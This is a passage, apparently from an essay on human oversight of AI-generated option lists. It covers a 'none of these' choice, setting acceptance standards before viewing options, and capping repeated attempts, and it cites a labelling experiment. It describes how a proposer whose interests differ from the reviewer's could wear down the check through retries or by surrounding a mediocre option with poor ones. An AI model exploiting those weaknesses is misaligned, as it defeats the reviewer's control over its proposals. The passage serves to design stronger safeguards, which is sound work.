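**A "none of these" answer** is quick to add and essential to any acceptance rule, but it works best if the official decides what counts as good enough before seeing the list. Otherwise, four poor policies can make a mediocre one seem acceptable. Repeated attempts can also weaken the safeguard. An official who wrongly accepts a bad list 10% of the time has a 41% chance of accepting at least one of five bad lists. The official should therefore limit the number of attempts or switch to another proposer after a rejection.

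In the closest test of this option, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez's labelling experiment, people tended to be less accurate when they could choose labels outside the AI system's set. But that system wasn't designed to steer anyone. The same freedom could be worth far more when the list-maker's interests differ from the reviewer's.
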